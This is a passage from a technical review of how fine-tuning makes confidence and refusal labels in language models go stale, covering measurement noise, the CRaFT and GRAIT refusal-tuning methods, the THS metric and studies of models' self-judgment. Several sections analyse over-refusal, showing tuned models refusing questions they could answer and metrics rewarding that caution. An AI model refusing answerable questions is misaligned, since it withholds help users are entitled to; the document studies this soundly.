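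Even with no randomness in the answers, a test set made up of failures can exaggerate improvement. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict what short programs print. One exam contained 889 programs that the model had failed to predict in four attempts. After the first round of training, correct answers on this exam rose from 12 to between 92 and 131 in four parallel runs. On a new exam of 2,340 programs, chosen without regard to the model's answers, average accuracy rose only from 8.3% to 8.7%. Training had also made some correct answers wrong, but the first exam could show almost none of these losses because the model had only 12 correct answers on it before training.

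Multiple-choice tests add lucky guesses when researchers score the chosen answer instead of its probability. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, assume that a model guesses evenly among k options when it does not know the answer. If its accuracy is a before training and b after, luck alone will turn a share

(1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1)

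of all questions from wrong to right, and an equal share from right to wrong. For an unchanged model with 66.8% accuracy on four-option questions, the share is 3.7% in each direction. After subtracting this kind of luck, Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 pairs of models before and after training. In widely used training procedures they found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with larger losses on questions about culture and general knowledge.

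### Separating drift from noise

Measuring the initial model twice solves much of the problem. The developer sorts questions into low and high groups by the first measurement, then compares the updated model with the second. Errors in the second measurement don't affect the sorting, so low-scoring questions no longer seem to improve merely because of how the developer chose them. The difference between the two measurements also shows how much movement to expect from an unchanged model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this movement prediction noise and recommends comparing models question by question, which can reveal much smaller differences than comparing their averages. Zhu and colleagues report no second measurement of their unchanged model.

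A developer can also subtract the noise mathematically. Let ĉ0 and ĉ1 be the measured success rates before and after training, each from K answers. The average over all questions of

(ĉ0 − ĉ1)² − ĉ0(1 − ĉ0)/(K − 1) − ĉ1(1 − ĉ1)/(K − 1)

is an unbiased estimate of the average squared drift, (p0 − p1)². This is the amount that drift would add to the Brier score of otherwise exact labels. It works well for a large training set even with ten answers per question, because the errors average out.

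Finding individual stale labels takes more sampling. With ten answers from each model, a success rate near 0.5 has to change by more than about 0.44 to reach two standard deviations. Detecting a change of 0.2 at the same threshold takes 50 answers from each model.

Following a model through many checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training) creates a further bias, because each checkpoint is another chance for the model to score well by luck. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used eight checkpoints per model and found that, depending on the model, 6.4% to 56.1% of questions were answered correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the end. If a model's success rate on a question stays at 0.5 throughout, and each of the eight checkpoints is measured with ten answers, the highest measurement will average 0.72, and the model will seem to have lost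 0.22 from its peak.

In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) correct for this by randomly splitting each checkpoint's answers into two halves. They use one half to choose the best checkpoint for a question and the other to estimate that checkpoint's success rate on the question, then swap the halves and average the results. On average, this method can understate forgetting but can't show it where none occurred. They applied it to models undergoing reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers it generates itself. They still found growing losses on mathematics problems from the training set, but only small losses on programming problems.

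Average accuracy can hide large changes on individual questions. In one of Shen and colleagues' mathematics runs, Qwen3-8B-Base's average success rate rose from 23.7% to 34.4%. They estimate that the success rate on each question rose by an average of 28.2 points up to that question's best checkpoint, then fell by an average of 17.5 points.

### Did discarding the improving questions help?

CRaFT's results show what happened to refusals when Zhu and colleagues removed the questions that seemed to be improving. They scored models by the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS), which simplifies to

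THS = C − W × (C0/W0),

where C and W are the tuned model's percentages of correct and wrong answers, and C0 and W0 are those of the initial model. Refusing questions at random leaves the score at zero. The table gives the results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, all in percent except THS.

| Training data | Correct | Wrong | Refused | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 66.8 | 33.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
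| Ordinary refusal tuning | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 20.4 |
| Certainty selection only | 57.5 | 15.3 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Drift filter only | 62.1 | 18.4 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| Both (CRaFT) | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 34.0 |

CRaFT refused far more questions than ordinary refusal tuning. For every 100 questions, it gave 10.6 fewer correct answers and 12.0 fewer wrong ones. Its THS was higher because wrong answers fell more than correct ones, and THS subtracts about two points for each wrong answer here, the initial model's ratio of correct answers to wrong ones. If a wrong answer lost only as many points as a correct one gained, the two methods would be almost equal, with 43.7 points for CRaFT and 42.3 for ordinary refusal tuning. CRaFT's refusals were better than random, since 85% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 75% for ordinary refusal tuning, but these results don't show that it fixes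 over-refusal.

Zhu and colleagues compared full CRaFT with a version without the drift filter, using two models and four question sets. In six of the eight comparisons, the same pattern appeared, with the filter raising THS, increasing refusals and reducing the number of correct answers. The exceptions were LLaMA2-7B-Chat on MMLU and on ARC-c, a set of school science questions. In these, the filter reduced refusals, but THS fell slightly, from 13.0 to 12.5 on MMLU and from 13.5 to 12.6 on ARC-c.

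The filter helped less without certainty selection. Compared with ordinary refusal tuning, it raised THS by less than one point in three of the eight comparisons and by 1.7 to 4.6 points in three others. It made no difference for LLaMA3 on Natural Questions and lowered that model's THS on ARC-c from 12.2 to 6.5.

The benefit also depended on the size of the trial run. For LLaMA3 on MMLU, full CRaFT scored 27.7 with 200 trial examples, 28.4 with 500, 34.0 with 1,000 and 31.2 with 1,629. The version without the drift filter scored 27.2, so the filter added between 0.5 and 6.8 points. The main results use 1,000 examples, the most favorable size. On TriviaQA, LLaMA2's score barely changed with trial size.

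CRaFT's training set may also have differed from the baseline's in size or balance, which could account for part of the effect. The stated settings for MMLU require 5,000 training questions, 4,000 of them refusals, but only 1,604 low-accuracy questions had not improved after the 1,000-example trial.

One possible reason that removing stale refusals leads to more refusing is that a cleaner division between known and unknown examples makes refusal easier to learn. An experiment in *GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this. They trained LLaMA3 on MMLU with three selections of known questions. It refused 43% of test questions when the known examples were those it had answered most reliably, 18% when they were chosen at random, and 11% when they were those it had answered least reliably. The improving questions that CRaFT discards may also be borderline, in which case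 removing them would sharpen the division whether or not their labels are stale.

An, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Purging the Gray Zone* that training on borderline questions is harmful, though they did not measure drift. They trained a linear classifier on a model's internal activations to predict whether the model could answer a question, then kept only the quarter of questions farthest from the classifier's dividing line. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, training on these questions gave a combined score for answering and refusing of 77.6, compared with 73.2 for training on the nearest quarter. Keeping only questions that the model got right or wrong ten times out of ten gave 76.2. This last filter reduces sampling noise but does not protect against drift, since labels at the extremes have the farthest to move.

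### Metrics tied to the initial model

Stale labels can also distort the evaluation. Many researchers sort the test questions by what the initial model knew and count a refusal as correct if that model got the question wrong. If the tuned model has since learned the answer, its refusal is a mistake but is still scored as correct.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with 100 imaginary test questions, 50 of which the initial model answers correctly. Two tuned models each answer 30 questions correctly, but the first gets 20 wrong and the second gets 15 wrong.

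| What the initial model did | Tuned model | Now correct | Now wrong | Now refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 50 | First | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Right on 50 | Second | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Wrong on 50 | First | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong on 50 | Second | 5 | 5 | 40 |

An existing honesty score averages two rates. One is the share of refusals among questions that the initial model got wrong, excluding those the tuned model now answers correctly. The other is the share of initially known questions that the tuned model does not refuse. The first model scores (40/50 + 40/50)/2 = 0.80. The second scores slightly lower, at (40/45 + 35/50)/2 = 0.794, although it gives as many correct answers and makes fewer errors. The metric penalizes its five extra refusals on formerly known questions and gives little credit for the five questions it has learned.

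THS avoids this by counting only the tuned model's correct, wrong and refused answers, whichever questions they fall on. It still depends on the initial model, which determines the penalty for an error. The penalty is about 2 points for LLaMA3 on MMLU, 4.1 on ARC-c and 0.7 on Natural Questions, so a model can score well on one set through caution that would help its score less on another. THS also can't show whether a particular refusal was justified. To judge that, a researcher would have to find out whether the tuned model could have answered, for instance by sampling answers under a prompt that doesn't invite refusal.

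An and colleagues still score their models with a table that divides questions by whether the initial model knew the answer. The table has no category for questions that the initial model got wrong and the tuned model gets right.

### Predicting which labels will change

A trial run is one way to predict drift, but Zhu and colleagues did not check whether the questions that improved in the trial also improved in the real run. The two runs used different data, and for LLaMA3 on TriviaQA, the trial's usual training set was a tenth the size of the real run's and its maximum learning rate was one eighth as high.

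GRAIT, by some of the same researchers, predicts the effect of each refusal example from gradients, which describe how training on that example would change the weights. For a small training step with learning rate η, the reduction in loss on question u from training on example o is approximately

η × (gradient for o · gradient for u).

If the gradients of two examples point in similar directions, training on one also helps with the other. GRAIT first keeps the refusal examples whose gradients best match the average refusal gradient over the unknown questions. It then gives more weight to examples that promote refusal on unknown questions without also promoting it on known ones. This method targets over-refusal directly and does not try to predict which questions the model will learn.

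On MMLU, LLaMA2 reached a THS of 20.1 with GRAIT, compared with 12.5 with CRaFT, and LLaMA3 reached 36.4, compared with 34.0. LLaMA3 again gave fewer correct answers with GRAIT than with CRaFT (50.4% against 53.3%) and fewer wrong ones (6.9% against 9.6%). Most of the improvement came from the first step, since dropping the weights lowered THS by less than one point on MMLU for either model.

The comparison on TriviaQA is less clear. The GRAIT paper reports LLaMA3 scores of 18.5 for GRAIT and 2.0 for CRaFT, but its rerun of CRaFT used adapters. The original CRaFT experiment trained all the weights and scored 21.5.

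In GRAIT's own analysis, examples that strongly promoted refusal on unknown questions also tended to promote it on known ones, with a correlation of 0.886, and the researchers conclude that over-refusal can be reduced but not eliminated. They also acknowledge that GRAIT treats training as static. The gradients describe the model at one point and, like labels, can go out of date as the weights change.

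Repeated sampling is a simpler way to predict changes, at least for facts that a model will gain. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the codes that biomedical databases assign to terms, such as GO:0005739 for "mitochondrion". Before training, they sampled 50 answers per term. They counted a code as latent knowledge if at least one answer was correct, even if the model's most probable answer was wrong.

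The model initially knew 22 of 800 terms from a database of human disease traits. Over 20 epochs, it gave the correct code at least once for 71.9% of the terms, including 98.4% of those with latent knowledge and 69.7% of the others. The first correct answer came after an average of 2.9 epochs for terms with latent knowledge and 11.4 for the others. Latent knowledge also predicted improvement on terms outside the training set. In a second database, the model's answers became correct for 22 of 379 such terms, nearly all of them among the roughly 40 with latent knowledge.

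A model that answers a question correctly 4% of the time has a 66% chance of getting all ten sampled answers wrong, so its label will usually be 0%, the same as for a fact it has never encountered. With 50 samples, the chance of getting every answer wrong falls to 13%. A developer could use the larger sample to identify the 0% labels most likely to become too low after fine-tuning.

Losses were harder to predict. In the second database, the model knew 43 terms before training, and 24 of them became wrong at least once over the 20 epochs, though some may have recovered by the end. Only presence in the training set clearly protected a term, reducing the rate of loss by about 90%. Latent knowledge had no detectable effect, but with only 43 terms the estimate was very imprecise, and the true effect could be anywhere from an 84% reduction in the rate of loss to a more than fourfold increase. The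 best available warning sign that a high label will go out of date is therefore that the question is missing from the training data. This agrees with the losses on untrained facts that Gekhman and colleagues observed.

Some changes may be impossible to predict from the initial model and the data. Schröder trained four models a second time on the same examples, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements such as the order of the examples. Average accuracy was about the same, but on 90 to 144 of the 2,340 exam questions, one model in each pair was right and the other wrong. Each model gave its most probable answer, so the differences came from training, not sampling. A trial run on the same data as the real run but with a different seed would therefore mispredict some of the labels that go stale.

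## Does a model's stated confidence adjust by itself when its knowledge changes?

An old confidence label does harm only if the updated model still states it. Training on the label teaches the model to state a particular number, but later changes to the weights can change that number too. Whether the model's stated confidence changes with its knowledge depends on what it learned from its labels.

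A model may have learned to compute its confidence from its internal state, for instance from how far one answer outweighs the alternatives. Old labels then do little harm, because the method the model learned from them should give a new result once the state changes. Or the model may have learned which numbers go with which questions and topics, such as high confidence for capital cities and low confidence for the birthplaces of minor painters. In that case, its stated confidence stays the same after the update even where its knowledge has changed, because the questions look the same.

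A model can also combine the two. Suppose its confidence on a question was accurate before the update, and a fraction w of any change in the success rate carries over to its confidence. It then states p0 + w(p1 − p0), and the extra Brier penalty is

(1 − w)² × (p1 − p0)².

For a question whose success rate rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the penalty is 0.25 if w = 0, 0.0625 if w = 0.5, and zero if w = 1. Adjusting halfway therefore avoids three quarters of the penalty.

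If confidence is state-based, an update should raise it on newly learned facts and lower it on forgotten ones, so AUROC should hold steady. If confidence is question-based, it should stay the same on every question, and AUROC should fall only to the extent that answers have switched between right and wrong. The update could also damage how the model computes confidence, so that its stated confidence changes in ways that don't match the changes in its knowledge.

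### Does a model have private information about its own success?

Confidence based on a model's internal state is useful only if that state contains information that the question alone does not give. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found little sign of such information after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU questions. Private information should have given each model an advantage in predicting itself. When they saw only the question, however, the two models were about equally good at predicting Qwen's success, and about equally good at predicting Llama's.

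Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suggest that such tests can hide an advantage because models tend to succeed on the same questions. They trained simple classifiers on the hidden states (internal activations produced while processing a question) of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each classifier used one model's hidden states to predict either that model's success or another model's. On full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage. However, any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a classifier could use one model's hidden states to predict another's success.

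The researchers then tested the same classifiers only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own hidden states now predicted its success about 5% better than the other model's did in all nine factual comparisons, but no better in mathematics. The 5% may overstate the private information, because any signs of its own model's success that the outside classifier relies on are misleading in this subset, where that model succeeds only on questions the other gets wrong.

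These questions resemble the ones with stale labels, where the initial model and the updated model disagree. General difficulty doesn't help predict success on them, so only information about the particular model can. Such information seems to exist for facts, but ordinary confidence training may do little to teach a model to use it, because difficulty already predicts success on most questions.

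### Yes/no judgments after a factual update

Fu and colleagues directly tested whether models' judgments of what they can answer change when their knowledge does. They fine-tuned seven models on the answers to trivia questions and asked each model, before and after fine-tuning, whether it could answer held-out questions correctly. The confidence score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The models had received no specific confidence training, so the experiment shows whether their existing self-judgment adjusts, not whether old confidence labels persist. It also measures yes/no judgments rather than stated percentages.

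| Model | Accuracy before | Change (points) | AUROC before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | +2 | 0.519 | −0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | +6 | 0.529 | −0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | +12 | 0.739 | −0.220 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | +7 | 0.724 | −0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | +6 | 0.762 | +0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | +4 | 0.819 | −0.026 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | +2 | 0.672 | −0.038 |

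Accuracy rose in all seven models, while AUROC fell in six. The decline in AUROC is less certain than that count makes it look. The two smallest models started near chance, so their AUROC had little room to fall, and among the other five only the 3B model's fell much. With 1,000 test questions, an AUROC near 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.016, so some of the smaller falls could be noise. If rises and falls were equally likely, AUROC would fall in at least six of seven models about 6% of the time.

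The 3B model made more errors in both directions. It answered "no" for 86% of the questions it could answer, up from 68%, and "yes" for 18% of those it could not, up from 8%. The 32B model mainly became more overconfident, answering "yes" for 73% of the questions it got wrong, up from 62%. A single correction to the level of confidence would therefore not suit every model.

Results for the 7B model varied widely with the training run:

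| Update to Qwen2.5-7B | Held-out accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning, seven-model comparison | 53% → 60% | 0.724 → 0.682 |
| Standard fine-tuning, separate comparison of model sizes | 47.2% → 55.8% | 0.735 → 0.592 |
| Standard fine-tuning, main experiment | 67.2% → 54.6% | 0.688 → 0.519 |
| Standard fine-tuning, average of three other seeds | 67.2% → 52.1% | 0.688 → 0.627 |
| Gentler update on corrected versions of the model's own answers | 67.2% → 67.9% | 0.688 → 0.603 |

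The three other seeds lost slightly more accuracy than the main run but kept much more discrimination. One likely reason is the batch size. These runs processed eight examples at a time on each processor instead of one, so they probably made fewer weight updates. The gentler update preserved accuracy but still reduced AUROC by 0.085, so preserving accuracy is evidently not enough to preserve the model's ability to distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

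Neither hypothesis fits the main run well. After it, the model answered "yes" to almost every question, whereas question-based confidence would have stayed where it was. A calculation shows how far unchanged scores could explain the fall in AUROC. Let a be the share of currently correct answers that were wrong before the update, and b the share of currently wrong answers that were right before. If these changes are unrelated to the scores, then

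new AUROC = 0.5 + (old AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b).

About 43% of the held-out answers would have had to change for 0.688 to fall to 0.519 this way, with 28% of all answers going from right to wrong and 15% from wrong to right. That is a lot for questions the model never trained on. It is more likely that five epochs of training only on answers disrupted the yes/no judgment itself.

The internal signals had also become less informative. The initial model's probability for its own answer ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.730. After the main run, the same measure scored 0.541, and agreement in meaning among sampled answers scored 0.567. Both measures come directly from the updated model's outputs, so they don't depend on old labels or on the model's skill at judging itself. After such an update, even a model with perfect access to its own answer probabilities could have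 learned little from them about which answers were right.

Fu and colleagues suggest that facts and judgments depend on different layers of the network. They corrupted part of the question and restored the hidden states one layer at a time. Restoring layers about two thirds of the way through the network best recovered the yes/no judgment, whereas earlier research had located factual associations about one third of the way through. Training on facts mainly changed the early and middle layers, while training on judgments mainly changed the late ones. Training on facts could therefore change the information reaching the late layers without training those layers to interpret it. This remains a conjecture, partly because the late signal appeared whether or not the model's answer was correct.

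A smaller intervention caused less damage. The researchers used MEMIT, a method that calculates weight changes to insert facts directly, on 200 facts. Accuracy on these facts rose from 3.5% to 64.0%, while AUROC on 1,000 unrelated trivia questions slipped only from 0.726 to 0.709. Among the edited facts, however, AUROC after the edit was 0.553, with a standard error of about 0.04. The model's judgment barely distinguished the facts it now produced correctly from those it didn't. (The AUROC of 0.594 before the edit is no useful baseline, since it rests on only seven correct answers.)

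### Does trained confidence transfer to an updated model?

EliCal, the confidence adapter from *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, relies on old labels. Fu and colleagues report that EliCal's AUROC was 0.810 with the initial Qwen2.5-7B and 0.618 after the gentler update, even though that update barely changed accuracy on held-out questions.

The two figures come from different versions of the adapter. The initial model used the released version, whose extensive training also changed the model's answers and lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 62.2%. The updated model used a lightly trained version that did not change its answers. Some of the gap could therefore come from the difference in confidence training.

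Other comparisons also show poor transfer. After the harsh main run, EliCal scored 0.644. In that test the adapter changed the model's accuracy from 54.6% to 58.7%, which suggests that it was the released version. On three other question sets, the researchers kept each model's answers fixed while EliCal scored them:

| Question set | Accuracy, initial → updated | EliCal AUROC, initial → updated |
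|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | 28.2% → 30.5% | 0.702 → 0.590 |
| Natural Questions | 37.6% → 38.1% | 0.735 → 0.579 |
| WebQuestions | 52.7% → 53.9% | 0.636 → 0.515 |

AUROC fell by between 0.11 and 0.16, although the update slightly improved accuracy on all three sets. The paper does not state whether both models used the same version of the adapter here, so the size of the effect is uncertain. For the judgment adapter that Fu and colleagues trained themselves, AUROC fell by only 0.044 over two later updates.

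### Evidence that self-judgment can follow a change

An older experiment with GPT-4o suggests that stated confidence may adjust by itself. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained the model to predict properties of its own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as whether a response would favor a short-term or a long-term option. They then fine-tuned it further to change its responses. Its self-predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%. Predictions learned purely from the old behavior should have matched the old behavior more often. But 35.4% is low, and the method failed on more complex tasks.

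*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises an objection to a related test, which checks whether one model predicts itself better than another model predicts it. The first model could do better because the two were trained differently, not because it has access to an internal state. Testing one model before and after a change avoids much of this problem, but the new behavior might simply be easier to predict.

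Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found evidence that fine-tuning can make a model's self-reports more accurate by making its behavior easier to predict. They fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behavior, then compared their self-reports with predictions based only on how other models behaved. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.218. But the predictions based on other models also improved, by 0.126, because fine-tuning had made Llama's behavior more like theirs. When Blandfort and Pawar instead trained Llama using Binder and colleagues' method, greater predictability accounted for essentially the whole gain.

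That training did teach Llama to predict individual responses, raising its accuracy on new categories from 45.8% to 73.6%. But it hardly affected the model's predictions of how it tends to behave across situations. Their average correlation with its behavior went from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's activations already contain information about the next response when it processes a prompt, so training only has to connect that information to the output. But a tendency across many situations isn't present in any single pass through the network.

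Confidence in a fact seems to fall between these cases. The relative strength of the possible answers is present in the model when it processes the question, but whether the strongest answer is true depends on facts outside the model.

Blandfort and Pawar also ran an experiment that closely resembles confidence training with old labels. They measured how readily four models agreed with statements, trained each model to predict these measurements, and then measured its behavior again. The training had changed the behavior the models were learning to predict. The table shows how well the trained models' predictions correlated with their old and new behavior in 40 categories left out of training.

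| Model | Average change in behavior | Correlation with old behavior | Correlation with new behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.269 | 0.736 | 0.934 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.117 | 0.949 | 0.851 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.051 | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.042 | 0.713 | 0.719 |

Qwen's predictions remained closer to its old behavior, as expected from question-based learning, while Llama's were closer to its new behavior. Llama's figures don't match the paper's conclusion that the tuned model partly described its old behavior. The other two models' behavior changed too little to distinguish the hypotheses.

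Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on half of a set of questions about fictional events, which raised its accuracy from 1.5% to 51.6%. They then trained its yes/no judgments of whether it knows an answer on ordinary trivia, with a method called ESMA. ESMA makes many randomly altered copies of the model, scores each on its answers and its separate yes/no judgments, and shifts the weights toward the higher-scoring copies. A correct answer with a "yes" earns two points, a wrong answer with a "yes" earns none, and any answer with a "no" earns one.

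The researchers measured discrimination by

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where H is the share of correctly answered questions on which the model says "yes", F is the share of wrongly answered questions on which it says "yes", and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that says "yes" equally often in both cases scores zero. On the fictional questions, d′ was 0.20 after the model had learned the facts and 0.65 after judgment training on trivia. Under the usual assumption of two normal curves with equal spread, these values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.56 and 0.68.

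Judgment training on one set of facts therefore improved the model's judgments about other facts that had no confidence labels. This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorized numbers for particular questions. Park and colleagues used fictional events so that the model couldn't rely on familiar names, but teaching it half the questions may have made the wording of those questions familiar. The accuracy near 50% suggests that the test included both halves. If so, the model could have recognized the questions it had trained on without checking whether it could retrieve the answers.

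The order of training also limits what the experiment can show about stale labels. The model learned the facts before it was trained on the judgments, so no confidence label was out of date. The low d′ of 0.20 before judgment training suggests that learning the facts did not by itself make the model good at recognizing which ones it knew.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

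Yax and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. They compared their ten models' trained confidence on multiple-choice questions with two quantities: accuracy, the probability that the model gives to the correct option, and output consistency, which measures how concentrated its probabilities are on one option. For a question with M options,

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy (spread) of the probabilities over the options. The result is 0 when all options are equally probable and 1 when one option has all the probability. The correct answer plays no part in the calculation.

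On arithmetic problems close to those used in training, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On medical questions from topics absent from training, it correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model gave high confidence to many medical questions on which it consistently chose a wrong answer.

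The same contrast appeared when the researchers tested models on other datasets. After training on arithmetic, models' confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as questions got further from the training questions (correlation 0.49). Confidence came to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later. When the researchers read confidence from the middle of the network instead of the end, it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy.

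This suggests that a trained model has both kinds of confidence. On questions similar to its training questions, it has learned how well it does on particular material, much as an outside observer could. On less similar questions, it relies on how concentrated its own answers are. Yax and colleagues did not update the models' knowledge after confidence training, but their results imply that old labels should persist most on the questions they were attached to and on similar ones.

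Joint training on new facts would then be the worst case, because the model learns the old confidence numbers on the same questions whose answers change. If a later update covers unrelated topics, confidence on those topics is more likely to change with the model's state. The evidence comes from multiple-choice questions that relatively small models answered without reasoning.

Confidence that changes with the model's state may still not track correctness. Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives 90% probability to a wrong option and divides the rest equally, so the correct option has 3.3%. Fine-tuning then moves the 90% to the correct option. Accuracy rises from 3.3% to 90%, but consistency is 0.69 both before and after, so confidence based on consistency would not change.

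Estimating confidence from the consistency of a model's answers would work better when training replaces scattered guesses about a fact with a stable answer. It would also work when the model forgets a fact, provided its answers become scattered. If the model instead learns to give the same invented answer every time, consistency rises while accuracy falls. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can produce such errors, as when Pletenev and colleagues' models replaced lost answers with ones from the new training set.

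The judgment adapter of Fu and colleagues shows the same weakness on open questions. They selected 1,149 trivia questions that the model had answered wrongly in all 16 attempts. The average confidence score was 0.41 when the model's most common wrong answer made up less than about a fifth of the attempts, and 0.81 when it made up more than about four fifths. Across all these questions, the correlation between consistency and confidence was a modest 0.24, so consistency explains only part of the judgment.

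Topical cues also influenced this adapter's confidence scores. Adding unrelated words before a question reduced the average score from 0.60 to 0.18, although accuracy rose from 40.8% to 42.4%. Adding related but incorrect sentences raised the score to 0.77, while accuracy fell to 39.7%. An update that makes material on a topic easier to recall could therefore raise confidence without improving the answers.

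On MATH problems, the adapter's AUROC was 0.60 when it judged from the question alone and 0.91 when it had the model's full written solution. A solution written by the updated model contains evidence of its current ability that the question can't provide, so confidence stated after reasoning may depend less on old labels. Fu and colleagues did not test this across an update.

### Can fine-tuning distort the internal signals?

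State-based confidence also requires that internal signals still track correctness after the update. *Confident in a Confidence Score* offers a test of this with token-probability and agreement scores. These use no confidence labels, so any decline must come from a change in the model. Across translation, question answering and mathematics, with six models and twelve scores, ranking became significantly worse in 43 of the 216 combinations and significantly better in 47.

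The direction of the error depended on the type of score. Fine-tuning tended to raise token probabilities on most outputs, whether or not the outputs had improved. For Llama 3.1 8B on a reading-comprehension test, confidence rose without quality improving in 44.9% of epoch-to-epoch changes, and both rose in only 8.3%. Scores based on agreement more often became too low relative to the change in quality.

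One reason may be that a model gives higher probability to text that resembles its training data. On some datasets, the researchers found small but statistically significant correlations between confidence and similarity to the fine-tuning examples. A model that had learned before fine-tuning to state high confidence when its token probabilities were high could therefore become overconfident afterward, even if it applied the same rule to its current probabilities.

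The effects for users were as mixed as the ranking results. The researchers fine-tuned the models on questions about common misconceptions and used the scores to pick out correct answers. AUROC was lower after fine-tuning in 35 of 72 comparisons. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the score based on average token probability fell from 0.687 to 0.553, while for BART, a much smaller model, it rose from 0.563 to 0.639. A developer cannot tell from the initial model alone which change to expect.

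## Can training be arranged so that the old labels stay true?

A model's stated confidence may not adjust when its knowledge changes, so a developer might try to keep its success rates from changing instead. One approach is to protect existing knowledge while training the model on answers. Another is to leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate component to estimate confidence.

### Hallucination as forgetting

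Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Every such error also makes a high-confidence label out of date. They argue that these errors are a form of forgetting, so methods that help neural networks retain earlier tasks should reduce them.

When Qwen 2.5 1.5B was trained on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know, its test accuracy on other facts it had known well peaked at 93% and then fell 15 points to 78% by the end of training. A model trained only on the known facts stayed at about 96%.

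The researchers then limited which weights could change. When they trained only the attention layers, test accuracy stayed at 93.1%, but the model learned just 1.0% of the new facts. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, it learned 94.1% of the new facts and test accuracy fell to 78.2%. Training one part of the feed-forward layers gave results in between, with 24.2% of the new facts learned and 88.3% test accuracy. Forgetting therefore depended mostly on how much the model learned. Freezing weights is useful when a developer wants to teach a format or style, but not when the aim is to teach facts. (Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers write that training the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting, which contradicts these figures.)

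### Testing the explanation

Kaplan and colleagues compared three possible causes of forgetting. If fine-tuning teaches a general habit of guessing, any unknown facts should do similar damage. If the model is running out of capacity, the damage should depend on the number of new facts. If new facts interfere with old ones, the damage should depend on how similarly the model represents their subjects.

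In one experiment, researchers taught a model which countries invented places belong to. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points from its peak when the names looked real, but by no more than 4 points when they were identifiers.

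Partly scrambled names gave intermediate results. With 10,000 facts of each kind, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for two degrees of scrambling, and 10.3 for realistic names. The drop was larger for the kinds of names whose internal representations in the model were more similar to those of real cities before training.

These results are strong evidence against a simple capacity limit. They are weaker evidence against a habit of guessing, because the model could have learned to guess only about names that resemble those in training. That habit would also do the most damage when the invented names looked real.

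The researchers explain interference with a simplified model of memory. Each subject has a key vector k and each answer an output vector u, and a matrix links the two. One training step on a new subject j, with answer a, changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

η⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩,

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan.

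Over many new facts, the model predicts that an old fact is less likely to be forgotten when

m / (η√(S/d))

is large. Here m is the margin by which the right answer outscores its nearest rival, S is the sum of squared overlaps with the new subjects, and d is the number of dimensions. Facts with narrow margins should be the easiest to lose. In line with this, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from 64% to 43%, a loss of 21 points compared with about 13 for HighlyKnown facts. Middling confidence labels may therefore need more protection than high ones. A developer could also measure the overlaps before training to see which labels are most at risk, though Kaplan and colleagues tested this prediction only on groups of names, not on individual questions.

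### Learning new facts while keeping old ones

Their remedy for a model that has to learn new facts is self-distillation. They first train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the question format, and save a frozen copy as the teacher. Training then continues on all the facts with the loss

L_task + λτ² KL(teacher ‖ student).

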